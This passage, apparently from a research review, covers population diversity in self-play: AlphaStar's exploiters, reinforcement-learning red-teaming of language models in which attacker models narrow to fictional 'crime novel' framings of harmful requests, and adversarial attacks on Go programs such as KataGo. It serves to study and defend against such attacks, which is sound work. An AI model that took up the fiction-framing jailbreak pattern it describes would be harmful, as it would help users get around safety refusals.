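But these were single-agent tasks, where a good score means the same thing throughout training. In self-play, a win rate depends on the opponents, so requiring a minimum win rate would exclude scissors from a population that plays only rock.

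The floor's effect also depends on which situations it covers. In *ROTATE*, Wang, Nativi and colleagues (2025) studied training partners rewarded for exposing a learner's poor teamwork in cooperative games. They add λ times each partner's score with its ideal teammate to this reward, and prove that this guarantees a minimum for that score. With λ = 3, the minimum is three-quarters of the way from the lowest score any partner could produce with the learner to the highest score any team could reach. But if the guarantee covers only games played from the start with the ideal teammate, the partner can still play badly in situations that arise only with the learner, so Wang and colleagues apply their objective to every situation that comes up in training.

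### Credit for success, and stronger opponents

A second remedy gives the diversity bonus only to agents that succeed. SMERL, an earlier method than DOMiNO, gives the bonus only while a policy is above the performance floor. When Zahavy and colleagues compared the two, SMERL sometimes did as well as DOMiNO but needed more tuning. The bonus that worked best for a set of ten policies produced no diversity in sets of other sizes.

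In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), Dharna, Lu and Clune compared several ways to balance novelty and success in a game of tag between a fast pursuer that turns slowly and a slower but more agile evader. A language model wrote the players as computer programs, 250 for each side. One method kept improving a single program per side, and another looked only for new ideas. A third saved every program that seemed new, but replaced a saved program with a similar one only if the similar one played better.

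Searching only for new ideas produced a wide range of programs. Its evaders were weak, but its pursuers did at least as well as human-written ones, so ignoring performance did not hurt both sides equally. The version that combined novelty and performance had the highest average on a measure that rewards both, while the best evader came from the version that only improved its programs. Dharna and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the methods' best players. The combined version accepted new kinds of program however badly they played, so it rewarded success only among similar programs.

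*AutoQD* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in six other tasks. Its method often produced the most diverse populations but tended to lose some performance. The paper warns that measuring only diversity or only performance can be misleading.

A third remedy is to choose opponents that are strong in different ways. *Diversifying AI* (2023) extended the chess program AlphaZero to represent a team of players, with a matchmaker that selects opponents for each one. The players developed different styles and specialized in different openings, and the team gained 50 Elo points over ordinary AlphaZero, equivalent to scoring about 57% against it. These differences did not make the team weaker, but the team could choose the most promising of its members' ideas, so the gain does not show that any one player had fewer weaknesses.

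### Weak agents that expose real flaws

All of these remedies risk excluding useful opponents. An agent can be weak on average and still beat a strong agent that no other agent can beat. *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (2026) points out that self-play searches for the most robust strategies, not for every way to beat a given opponent.

The StarCraft program AlphaStar shows why the second aim matters. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, trained it in a league with three kinds of agent:

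- Three main agents learned to beat everyone. They played themselves and past members of the league, and met the opponents that gave them the most trouble more often.
- Three main exploiters learned to beat the main agents. The league saved a copy of an exploiter once it won more than 70% of its games against all of them, or when it ran out of time. The exploiter then returned to its starting weights to look for another weakness.
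- Six league exploiters looked for strategies that nobody in the league could beat. They had a 25% chance of returning to their starting weights each time the league saved a copy.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) compares the exploiters to friends who help a player practise against particular strategies. They are meant to expose the main agents' flaws, not to win as often as possible against everyone. Vinyals and colleagues note that the exploiters' own strategies might be easy for other agents to exploit. The unusual style that beats strong Go programs may be another narrow strategy that exposes a serious flaw.

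Suppose a league has ten members, and an exploiter beats the best one 80% of the time but the other nine only 25% of the time. Its average win rate is 30.5%, so most performance floors would exclude it. If the best member trained equally against everyone, it could ignore this exploiter and still have a good average. AlphaStar keeps its main agent from ignoring such opponents by choosing each opponent with probability proportional to (1 − *x*)ᵖ, where *x* is the main agent's win rate against that opponent. With *p* = 2, an opponent that the main agent beats 20% of the time comes up 64 times as often as one it beats 90% of the time.

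Vinyals and colleagues tested the value of exploiters in a simpler setting with one map and one race. Relative population performance compares whole leagues and is higher for leagues that are harder to exploit.

| League | Main agents' Elo rating | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1824 | 62% |

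This is good evidence that specialists can make a league stronger, although larger leagues may also have benefited from having more agents in training. It is weaker evidence for diversity bonuses, because the exploiters were rewarded for winning. They became different because they had different opponents and were repeatedly reset to their starting weights.

The main agents did have a more direct incentive to vary their play. In some games, they earned extra reward for following a strategy taken at random from human games, even if another strategy might have worked better. This reward raised their rating from 1400 to 1540 in the simpler setting. So rewarding something other than winning can help, at least when the alternatives are strategies that skilled people use.

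The final AlphaStar agents ranked above 99.8% of active human players, but Vinyals and colleagues caution that those matches did not measure how well people could exploit the agents over repeated games. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional player, said he could still spot some of the system's weaknesses.

### What a strong opponent must learn

The average win rate in the opening example doesn't show how Policy B performs against each opponent, which matters most. With ten opponents, a 45% average could mean that B wins 45% of its games against each of them, which may come from mediocre play. It could also mean that B wins 90% against the strongest opponent and 40% against each of the others, which points to a flaw in the strongest opponent. A performance floor based on the average treats both cases the same.

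An enforced difference is useful if it changes what a strong opponent must learn. Lauffer and colleagues illustrate this with a small cooperative game in which a learner has two good moves, each suited to a different partner. A partner that always ruins the game teaches the learner nothing, because no reply helps. A partner suited to the move the learner neglects gives the learner a reason to use that move more. The learner eventually uses each move half the time, which guarantees an average score of at least 0.5 with any partner that meets the best-response requirement.

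The same distinction applies in competition. Suppose a strong opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays paper half the time, and rock and scissors a quarter of the time each. A player who always resigns gives the opponent no reason to change, because every move wins. A player who always chooses scissors is also weak, since anyone who notices can win every game with rock. But always choosing scissors scores an average of 0.25 per game against this opponent, which now has to play less paper.

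## What narrows the attacks during training

An attacker's range of attacks can shrink because of the opponent it faces, the reward it earns or the optimizer that updates its weights. The range can also appear to shrink when it hasn't, if the diversity measure is affected by something other than variety.

### How AdvGRPO's attacker narrowed

AdvGRPO is the system in which Bullwinkel and colleagues train an attacker and a defender in turn. In co-training, both models come from the Qwen2.5 family. The attacker has 7 or 14 billion parameters and the defender has 7 billion. GPT-4.1 acts as judge. It marks the defender's answer out of 10 for how closely it matches the harmful request (*a*), how harmful it is (*c*) and how detailed it is (*d*), and the attacker earns

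*a* × (*c* + *d*) / 200

An answer with marks of 8, 6 and 4 gets a reward of 0.4, while one that ignores the request gets zero, however harmful it is. A second reward, with half the weight, goes to attacks that are coherent, keep to the original request and follow the strategy in the attacker's instructions. AdvGRPO normalizes each reward separately within a group before combining them, so a reward that varies little still affects the total.

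Neither reward depends on how an attack compares with the attacker's other attacks, and the score for following instructions may favour repetition. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the attacker settled on a few framings. In a sample from an attacker trained against a fixed GPT-4.1, nearly every attack presents the request as material for a thriller or crime novel, and only the phrasing changes.

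The defender co-trained against the larger attacker improved on every safety test, but it improved least on DAN, a collection of role-play jailbreaks that people had shared online.

| Test | Attack success before training | After training | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 4.7% | 75% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 21.2% | 75% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 1.7% | 93% |
| DAN | 39.3% | 24.0% | 39% |

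Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that the narrow attacks may explain the weak result on DAN, but they did not train a second defender against a more varied attacker to test this. They report that another co-training system, AdvGame, reduced the DAN figure to 10.3% for the same base model. However, AdvGame uses a different update rule, and they give no measure of how varied its attacks were.

### Varied wording and varied strategy

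Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to stop the narrowing, both of which act on the entropy of the attacker's next token (a word or part of a word).

One remedy was a bonus for entropy in the first five tokens of an attack, which usually set its framing. The bonus applied only when entropy fell below a set level, and it grew when attacks were failing. It was hard to tune. With a maximum weight of 0.1, entropy stayed moderate, but at 0.15 the bonus overwhelmed the other rewards and the attacks became incoherent.

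The other remedy, on-policy entropy-flow optimization (OPEFO), estimates whether the update to each token will raise or lower entropy. It then rescales the two groups of updates so that their effects on entropy cancel out, without adding a bonus.

| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per token at the end | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |
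| Average distance in meaning between attacks on one request | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

The bonus increased the attacks' spread in meaning by about 13% but lowered the attacker's success rate by ten points. The attacker also wrote about documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but it still placed every request in a harmless fictional or professional setting. OPEFO changed almost nothing, apparently because the gains and losses in entropy were already nearly balanced.

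Token entropy can be high even when an attacker uses only one strategy. Suppose one attacker always uses a crime-novel framing but picks uniformly at random from 16 opening phrases, which gives an entropy of 4 bits. Another attacker uses two unrelated strategies equally often, each with a fixed opening, and has an entropy of 1 bit. An entropy bonus favours the first attacker, although a defender would learn more from the second.

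Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that the reward favours any framing that works reliably and gives the attacker no reason to try another, so the remedy should reward new strategies, as DACE does. That is plausible, but all three attackers in this experiment had the same reward and a fixed opponent. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the opponent, and it doesn't show how well changing either one would work in co-training.

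### Measuring how much variety survives

Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, set out to reproduce the narrowing with a simpler reward. The attacker is Qwen2.5-14B and the defender is Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. Training goes as follows:

1. The attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests.
2. The defender answers, and a classifier built on Llama 2 labels each attack a success or a failure.
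3. The attacker earns 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and GRPO updates it on at most 512 of the attacks.
4. After every second attacker update, the defender trains on up to 64 successful attacks, where it learns to prefer a short refusal, and up to 32 harmless requests.

To track variety, Tava had the attacker write eight attacks for each of 26 other requests after every update. An encoder turned each attack into an embedding. For each request *b*, *d_b* is the average distance between pairs of attacks on that request. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares these distances with those of the untrained attacker:

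ADR = Σ *d_b* after training / Σ *d_b* before training

In the second of Tava's three runs, the average distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, so the ADR was 0.60. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as before. Because the formula adds the distances before dividing, requests that started with more varied attacks count for more. If the distances for two requests start at 0.30 and 0.10 and both end at 0.12, the ADR is 0.24/0.40 = 0.6, even though attacks on the second request became more varied.

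ADR also compares each attack only with other attacks on the same request. An attacker that used a different trick for each request, but repeated it in all eight attacks on that request, would score near 0.

After 24 attacker updates and 12 defender updates, fresh samples from the three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over the same period, the share of requests on which the first attack succeeded against the untrained defender rose from 4% or less to 85%, 58% and 77%. In two of the runs, ADR rose to 1.41 and 1.66 before falling as the attacks narrowed.

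The three runs agree, which is good evidence that the effect is real in this setting, though they all used the same 26 test requests. Tava also decided to stop after seeing that ADR had fallen below the threshold of 0.75 in every run, which makes the statistical results look somewhat stronger than they are.

Some of the loss in diversity comes from the attacks getting longer. The encoder produced more similar embeddings for longer attacks even before training, and in two runs the attacks roughly doubled in length. When Tava compared attacks of similar length, the ADRs were 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72, which is a loss of about 30% instead of 38%.

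ADR doesn't measure the number of strategies either. Tava sorted successful attacks into seven families, such as role play, fictional or hypothetical framing, and asking for the content in another format. By the last update, hypothetical framing made up 79% of successes in the first run but 32% in the third, where three other families each had between 17% and 30%. The effective number of families, calculated as for Self-RedTeam's tactics, was about two in the first run and four in the third, yet their ADRs were almost equal. The attacks in the third run had grown more alike within families without becoming concentrated in one family.

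These runs also show that attacks can narrow even when the attacker and defender don't share a backbone, since Qwen and Phi come from different companies. The attacks in Bullwinkel and colleagues' study also narrowed against GPT-4.1. A shared backbone could still make narrowing worse, but neither study tested this by comparing a related pair of models with an unrelated one.

### The same training with a frozen defender

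The replication couldn't identify what narrowed the attacks because every run had a learning defender and the same kind of update. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) therefore compared the original recipe with two variations, one that kept the defender frozen and one that halved the attacker's learning rate. In the results below, an iteration is one attacker update, and success is the share of all test attacks that beat the untrained defender.

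| Version | ADR, iteration 12 | Success, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Success, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning defender | 0.891 | 50.0% | 0.552 | 83.7% |
| Frozen defender | 0.496 | 61.1% | 0.519 | 67.3% |
| Learning defender, half the learning rate | 0.995 | 16.3% | 0.705 | 53.4% |

Halfway through training, the attacker facing a learning defender had kept most of its variety, while the one facing a frozen defender had lost half. By the end, the difference in variety between them was 0.033, too small to distinguish from zero.

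The slower attacker seems to have done best, but it was also the least successful, so Tava compared the versions at similar success rates. When 40–50% of attacks succeeded, the average ADR was 0.93 with a learning defender, 0.75 at half the learning rate and 0.68 with a frozen defender. When 70% or more succeeded, it was 0.55 with a learning defender and 0.51 with a frozen one. The lower learning rate therefore seems to have slowed the whole process, including the attacker's improvement. The learning defender preserved variety at middling success rates, but this advantage nearly disappeared once the attacker became strong. The averages for the middle range are based on only one to four checkpoints per version.

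Each version also had only one run, and chance differences between runs were large. The versions with learning and frozen defenders followed identical procedures until the first defender update, yet their ADRs already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. Tava planned the iteration 12 comparison in advance but decided to continue to iteration 24 only after seeing its results, so the later readings are exploratory.

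Tava estimates that a learning defender delays the narrowing by about six iterations, because ADR first fell below 0.75 at iteration 10 with the frozen defender and at iteration 16 with the learning one. But in the three earlier runs, which also had a learning defender, ADR first fell below 0.75 at updates 12, 10 and 11, almost as early as with the frozen defender. The attacks had still narrowed more with the frozen defender by iteration 12, when ADR was about 0.50, compared with 0.70 to 0.89 in the four runs with a learning defender. So a learning defender probably slows the narrowing, but six iterations may overstate the delay.

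### Six possible causes

Tava considered six explanations for the narrowing and compared each with the records from training.

| Possible cause | How it would narrow the attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defender adaptation | The defender learns to resist some attacks, so fewer kinds still work | Not required, since attacks also narrowed against a frozen defender |
| Success edge | Some attacks work better than others, and the attacker comes to favour them | Present in every version, but its source is unknown |
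| Reward reinforcement | Each update makes successful attacks more likely, so the next batch contains more of them | Fits all the records, but nobody has tested it directly |
| Row cap | Training on only 512 attacks per update overrepresents some kinds | Ruled out, since the selected attacks were as varied as the rest |
| Update size | A few very large updates push the attacker into a narrow range | Ruled out as the main cause, though large early updates may have given narrowing a head start |
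| Measurement | Longer attacks, or quirks of the encoder, lower ADR without any loss of strategies | Length explains part of the fall |

Reward reinforces attacks that succeed, and attacks similar to earlier successes succeed more often, so together these effects narrow the range of attacks. An attack whose closest match in the previous iteration had succeeded was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than other attacks. Successful attacks were also more alike than attacks in general at all 72 updates of the three earlier runs.

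Tava tracked the most common four-word opening in each iteration as a sign of the attacker's dominant pattern. When the defender was learning, the most common opening appeared in 7–16% of training attacks in iterations 7 to 11 and 83–88% in iterations 21 to 24. Yet attacks with that opening worked only moderately more often than the others, which still succeeded about half the time late in training.

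GRPO's formula explains how a small edge can have this effect. Suppose 10% of attacks use an opening that succeeds 35% of the time, and the rest succeed 21% of the time, roughly as Tava found midway through training. The overall success rate is 22.4% and the standard deviation is 0.417, so the average advantages are

common opening: (0.35 − 0.224) / 0.417 = +0.30

other openings: (0.21 − 0.224) / 0.417 = −0.03

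Now suppose the opening has spread to 85% of attacks and succeeds 62% of the time, against 52% for the rest. The mean is now 60.5%, and the average advantages become +0.03 and −0.17. Training at first promotes the common opening and later suppresses the other attacks, although the reward has not changed. Tava measured much the same pattern, with average advantages of +0.07 to +0.28 for the common opening in iterations 9 to 14, and −0.12 to −0.18 for the others in iterations 17 to 21.

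This explanation of how the reward could narrow the attacks is convincing, but it is still an inference. Tava did not measure whether particular attacks became more likely after an update, and it did not change the reward. In the three earlier runs, a family's share of successes barely predicted whether the attacker would use that family more in the next iteration. DACE comes closer to a direct test because it compared runs with and without a coverage reward. The attacker filled far fewer cells without it.

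Fictional framing may have a higher success rate because Phi-4-mini is more vulnerable to it, or because the classifier more readily labels an answer as harmful when it appears inside a story. In the second case, the attacker is converging on a bias in the classifier. Testing the same attacks on another defender, and having people or a second classifier label them, would help tell the two apart.

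How much the attacks narrow is also unsettled, because the result depends on the measure. ADR fell by almost half with a learning defender, or by about a third after adjusting for length. The overlap in three-word sequences hardly changed, which suggests little or no narrowing. In one of the earlier runs, the mix of attack families became more balanced while the attacks within each family became more similar. Every ADR figure comes from one encoder, and nobody has counted the strategies by hand.

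### Why reinforcement learning makes a model more predictable

Work on mathematical reasoning offers a more general explanation. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies the entropy of a model's next token during training. Across eleven models, the same work found that entropy had fallen by 73% after the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training. By then, the models had also made 76% of their eventual gain in performance. A simple curve fits the relationship:

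*R* = −*a*e^*H* + *b*

where *R* is performance, *H* is entropy, and *a* and *b* are constants for a given model and dataset. When entropy reaches zero, performance can rise no further than *b* − *a*.

The same work also derives what makes entropy fall. A language model gives each possible token a score and turns the scores into probabilities. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −Cov(log *P*, Δ*z*)

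where *P* is the probability of a token, Δ*z* is the change in its score, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. Updates raise the scores of tokens with high advantages. Entropy therefore falls when the likely choices are also the successful ones, and rises when unlikely choices do better.

The formula also works for a choice between attacks. Suppose an attacker uses attack A 80% of the time and attack B 20%. If an update raises A's score by 0.1 relative to B's, the covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × ln 4 × 0.1, and entropy falls by about 0.022 nats. If B's score rises by 0.1 instead, entropy rises by the same amount.

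This account is consistent with both sides of the argument about competition. A defender that learns to resist the attacker's favourite attack can make the covariance negative, but only until the attacker has a new favourite. Tava cites this account to show that the reward explanation is plausible, but did not measure the covariance.

The account suggests limiting the updates with the highest covariance. According to verl's *Recipe* (2025), documentation for a training library, one such method raised the average score on seven mathematics tests from 45.8 to 52.2 for a 32-billion-parameter model and from 38.6 to 40.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not try these methods, so their two failures don't rule out every remedy of this kind. Still, keeping several possible next words open may help a model find a better solution to a mathematics problem, but an attacker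 can do the same and still tell the same story. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of reinforcement learning runs, also found that limiting high-covariance updates slowed collapse but didn't always prevent it.

The optimizer may matter more than Tava's table suggests. GRPO usually limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability. In Tava's experiments, the reward for making a successful token more likely stops once its probability reaches 1.2 times its starting value. A token that starts at 50% can rise to 60% before this happens, but one that starts at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. The limit therefore holds back rare choices that work. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) finds that this upper limit reduces entropy, while the matching lower limit raises it.

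*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that entropy fell steadily even when rewards were random, so the fall could not have come from some answers being better than others. The paper attributes part of the fall to these limits and warns that the covariance formula becomes inaccurate when they apply. Tava used the same limits in every version and did not include them among the six causes. The results rule out the row cap and make update size an unlikely main cause, but they don't rule out the optimizer as a whole.

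### Narrowing without an opponent

Imitation can narrow a model's behaviour even without an opponent. In *When Reasoning Narrows the Move*, Sha, Tan and Simchi-Levi (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on good moves in tic-tac-toe and three larger variants. A solver can identify the best moves in a position, so they could ask how much variety a model had to give up to play well.

Suppose a position has *n* legal moves, *k* of them optimal, and a model chooses an optimal move with probability *p*. Its entropy is highest if it spreads its choices evenly within each group:

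maximum entropy = *h*(*p*) + *p* log₂ *k* + (1 − *p*) log₂(*n* − *k*)

Here *h*(*p*) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*. With six legal moves, two of them optimal, and a probability *p* = 0.75 of playing an optimal move, the maximum entropy is 0.81 + 0.75 + 0.50 = 2.06 bits. A model that always picks the same optimal move when it plays well, and the same bad move when it doesn't, has only 0.81 bits. Its accuracy is the same, so accuracy can't explain the 1.25-bit difference.

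Models trained on one optimal move per position lost much of their variety in the first few passes through the data, often before they became accurate, and their entropy fell well below this maximum. Sha and colleagues sampled only eight moves per position, which tends to underestimate entropy. That would exaggerate the gap, but it doesn't explain why the models became less varied during training.

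Training on all the optimal moves preserved more variety than training on single moves, with the same positions and number of examples. Adding randomness afterwards helped much less. When Sha and colleagues raised the sampling temperature from 0.3 to 0.8, the entropy of whole games rose by 0.73 for the original model but only 0.09 for the model trained on single moves. Changing the prompt alone could also narrow play. In 200 games against one simple opponent, the original model produced 96 different games, but only 6 after an automatic method had improved its prompt.

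The experiments used small games and mostly one model, and none of the training was self-play. The result still matters for attackers, because systems such as MAGIC and DACE begin by imitating written examples. If those examples show only one way to attack each kind of request, the attacker may lose alternatives before it starts training against a defender.

### Whether a learning defender can prevent the loss

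At iteration 12, Tava's results looked much like those from Self-RedTeam, where the co-trained attacker was far more varied than the one with a fixed target. By iteration 24, that difference had almost disappeared in Tava's results. The two findings are compatible if a learning defender delays narrowing without preventing it. Wallace and colleagues' report that early versions of GPT-Red often collapsed against a single learning defender also fits this explanation. But the explanation may not apply to Self-RedTeam, which uses one model for both roles, lets it reason privately and has a different update rule. Longer training might or might not erase its co-trained attacker's advantage in variety.

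Tava's experiment was also a weak test of the argument for competition, which assumes that the defender learns to resist the attacker's favourite attack. Each defender update took only about 12 optimizer steps. Late in training, 57–65% of attacks still beat the current defender, and the most common opening succeeded 62% of the time. The attacker never had to give up its favourite, so the records can't show what it would have done if that attack had stopped working.

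Bullwinkel and colleagues report a collapse in attack diversity even though AdvGRPO's defender became much harder to beat. But they give no diversity figures for the co-trained attacker and no comparison with a frozen defender, so the defender may have slowed the collapse without the results showing it. A fairer test would train the defender until the attacker's most common attack mostly failed, then continue long enough to see whether the attacker found a different strategy or kept rewording the old attack.

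## Whether new data, networks, search or opponents remove a shared weakness

Researchers have tested what happens in Go when an attacker's usual attack stops working. They trained a strong program to resist an attack, retrained the attacker, and repeated this for nine rounds. In other experiments, they changed the program's training data, its network or how much it searches, then trained a new attacker to see whether the weakness remained. Go suits these tests because its rules decide who wins, so there is no trained judge whose errors both players could share.

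### An opponent that wins lying down

The method comes from the earlier work on simulated robot contests, *Adversarial Policies*. *Adversarial Policies* started with agents trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. It froze each agent and trained an adversary against it for 20 million steps, less than 3% as many. The adversary earned a reward only for winning and had no access to the agent's weights.

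In one game, a runner tries to get past a blocker. A blocker from the original self-play training won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up.

To find out why the adversary won, the researchers hid the blocker's position from the runner. The runner then beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost 78% of its games to the ordinary blocker. So the adversary had been winning through what the runner saw, not by getting in its way. Unfamiliar behaviour wasn't enough to cause the failure, since blockers that moved at random or stayed limp won less than 1% of games.

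The weakness varied among agents with the same lineage. In a sumo contest, where falling over loses the game, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One agent fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle the adversary. Against two others trained from different random seeds, adversaries won only 62% and 45% of games, fewer than ordinary opponents did.

Training an agent further against an adversary protected it from that adversary. But when the researchers repeated the attack, they found a new adversary that won differently, by physically interfering with the agent. According to *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training*, the retrained agents also became worse against ordinary opponents.

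These experiments don't show whether more skilful agents would have such weaknesses too, because the simulated athletes were much less capable than people.

### How the attack on KataGo works

Researchers tested this on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, which learned by self-play in much the same way as AlphaZero. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a tree search uses both to look ahead. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of future positions the program examines before each move.

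Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked the strongest KataGo network of 2022. They trained each adversary as follows:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and uses KataGo's network design and training improvements.
2. It plays complete games against a frozen copy of KataGo. When it searches, it uses KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.
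3. Training uses only the adversary's moves, so that it learns to beat KataGo instead of imitating it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it moves on to a harder opponent, first a later version of KataGo and then one that searches more.

The first adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under KataGo's scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then wrote a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games. A hand-written rule can therefore remove a weakness if someone can describe exactly what goes wrong.

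Repeating the training against the patched KataGo produced the cyclic attack. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, usually around a smaller group, and then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often corrects this only one move before the capture.

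The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting that Wang and colleagues estimate to be much stronger than the best human players. The adversary still loses to amateurs, so it clearly had not become a better player in general. Its training took about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's, so finding the attack required a fair amount of computation.

The adversary had the same kind of network as KataGo and a similar search method, and differed mainly in its starting weights, opponent and goal. An agent therefore doesn't need a new kind of network to find a blind spot that years of self-play missed. This is evidence against the strongest version of the common-origin argument, in which agents made in the same way cannot expose one another's weaknesses. Such agents may still miss some weaknesses, and removing a weakness is harder than finding it.

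### How far the attack carries over to other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The adversary was at a disadvantage in these games because it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, and the other programs often replied differently. The low win rates are therefore weak evidence that the weakness belongs mostly to KataGo.

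People can adjust to an unfamiliar opponent more easily than these agents can. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would let a human professional beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits. Other people later used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Sai and FineArt.

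The human wins are better evidence of a shared weakness than the adversary's few wins. They show that one strategy works on several programs once the attacker adapts the details, and that testing the same frozen attacker on new targets can greatly underestimate what those targets have in common. These programs came from separate training runs, so their weakness cannot depend on one set of weights. But the open-source programs all learned by similar self-play, searched in a similar way and used convolutional networks, so the wins can't show which of these matters. (FineArt is closed, though its design is probably similar.)

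Even versions of KataGo from a single training run were not equally vulnerable. An attack that beat the latest version also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through training, but not on an even earlier one. Attacks on that earliest version did not work well on later ones either.

### Adding training positions

Self-play gives a program little practice with positions it rarely reaches, so the simplest remedy is to add those positions to its training. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic attack was already under way. They later added more positions that online players had found, and the share of such games grew to a few tenths of a percent.

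Against a network from May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games at 32 visits and about 6% of games at 11 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained it further against the newer networks, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack but in a slightly different form.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues continued this test in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), using networks that had received more than twice as much of the added training. A retrained cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. The developers also added positions from this attack to the training, but another cyclic adversary, which used a larger, more elongated ring, then won 56% of games against the May 2024 network, even at 65,536 visits.

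Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that does not involve rings. They trained an adversary against the December 2023 network, starting from an early version of Wang and colleagues' program that had not yet learned the cyclic attack. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, a level of search at which KataGo is already superhuman. Its training used 6% as much computing power as KataGo's.

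The gift attack is named for the two stones that KataGo gives away for no good reason. KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but the rules forbid that capture because it would repeat an earlier board position. A group of the adversary's stones that had seemed dead then comes back to life. KataGo should have been able to avoid this, since its network receives an input that directly marks the moves this rule forbids.

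The added positions therefore stopped the attacks they came from, but the general weakness to cyclic attacks remained, as did at least one unrelated weakness. The experiment isolates the effect of new data fairly well, because the developers kept the same kind of network, search and self-play. But it tested only a small amount of data, built around already known attacks. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might still make a Go program fully robust, since defending against any one fixed attack takes little compute.

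### Nine rounds of attack and defence

A learning opponent could supply such a collection automatically. Tseng and colleagues started with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic adversary, and alternated between them:

1. They trained KataGo until its results against the latest adversary stopped improving. It played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of that adversary and the rest against itself.
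2. They froze KataGo and trained the adversary until it won most games at a chosen level of search, or until it had used up its computing budget.
3. They repeated both steps, for nine rounds in all.

KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. It also stayed resistant to earlier adversaries, and later adversaries could still beat earlier versions of KataGo. The two players were therefore making progress rather than just cycling through the same few strategies.

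The final version of KataGo was still exploitable. The last adversary won 42% of games against it at 65,536 visits, after training with 26% as much computing power as its opponent. Tseng and colleagues then trained a new adversary outside the nine rounds, again starting from a point before the cyclic attack had appeared. It used less than 5% as much computing power as the defended program's training and won 81% of games at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits it won only 4%, and more training did not help.

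Testing with only this second adversary would have made KataGo look nearly safe at 4,096 visits, although the last adversary from the nine rounds was beating the same network with 16 times as much search. Similarly, three intermediate versions of KataGo seemed hard to beat during the rounds, until the final adversary beat them too. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the adversaries trained against those three versions had got stuck, and that the versions were no more robust than the last version.

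Repeated competition also did little to broaden the attacks. All the adversaries in the nine rounds captured rings of stones, varying the ring's size and position and the shape of the stones inside it. People find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had to learn them largely one at a time.

Each adversary started from the one before it, which partly explains the repetition. But the separate adversary, which had never learned the cyclic attack, also found it. The attack kept working after small adjustments, so training put no pressure on the adversary to find a different one. The experiment shows that nine rounds with one attacker were not enough, but not what would happen after 90 rounds or with several different attackers. The main obstacle is computing power, because the attacks took 18 times as much as the defences.

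### Replacing the convolutional network

A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. KataGo's developer suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, one that fails when the group forms a large ring. A vision transformer can relate distant points directly, so it might avoid the problem.

Tseng and colleagues tested this by training a Go program built on a vision transformer. They used a method much like KataGo's, but trained the new program only on its own games, so it could not have inherited the weakness from games played by convolutional programs.

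A Go program built on a transformer was still vulnerable. Wang and colleagues' original adversary, which had never played a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After further training against the program, the adversary won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The transformer misjudged rings of stones even on an 11-by-11 board, where the rings are much smaller than on the standard 19-by-19 board.

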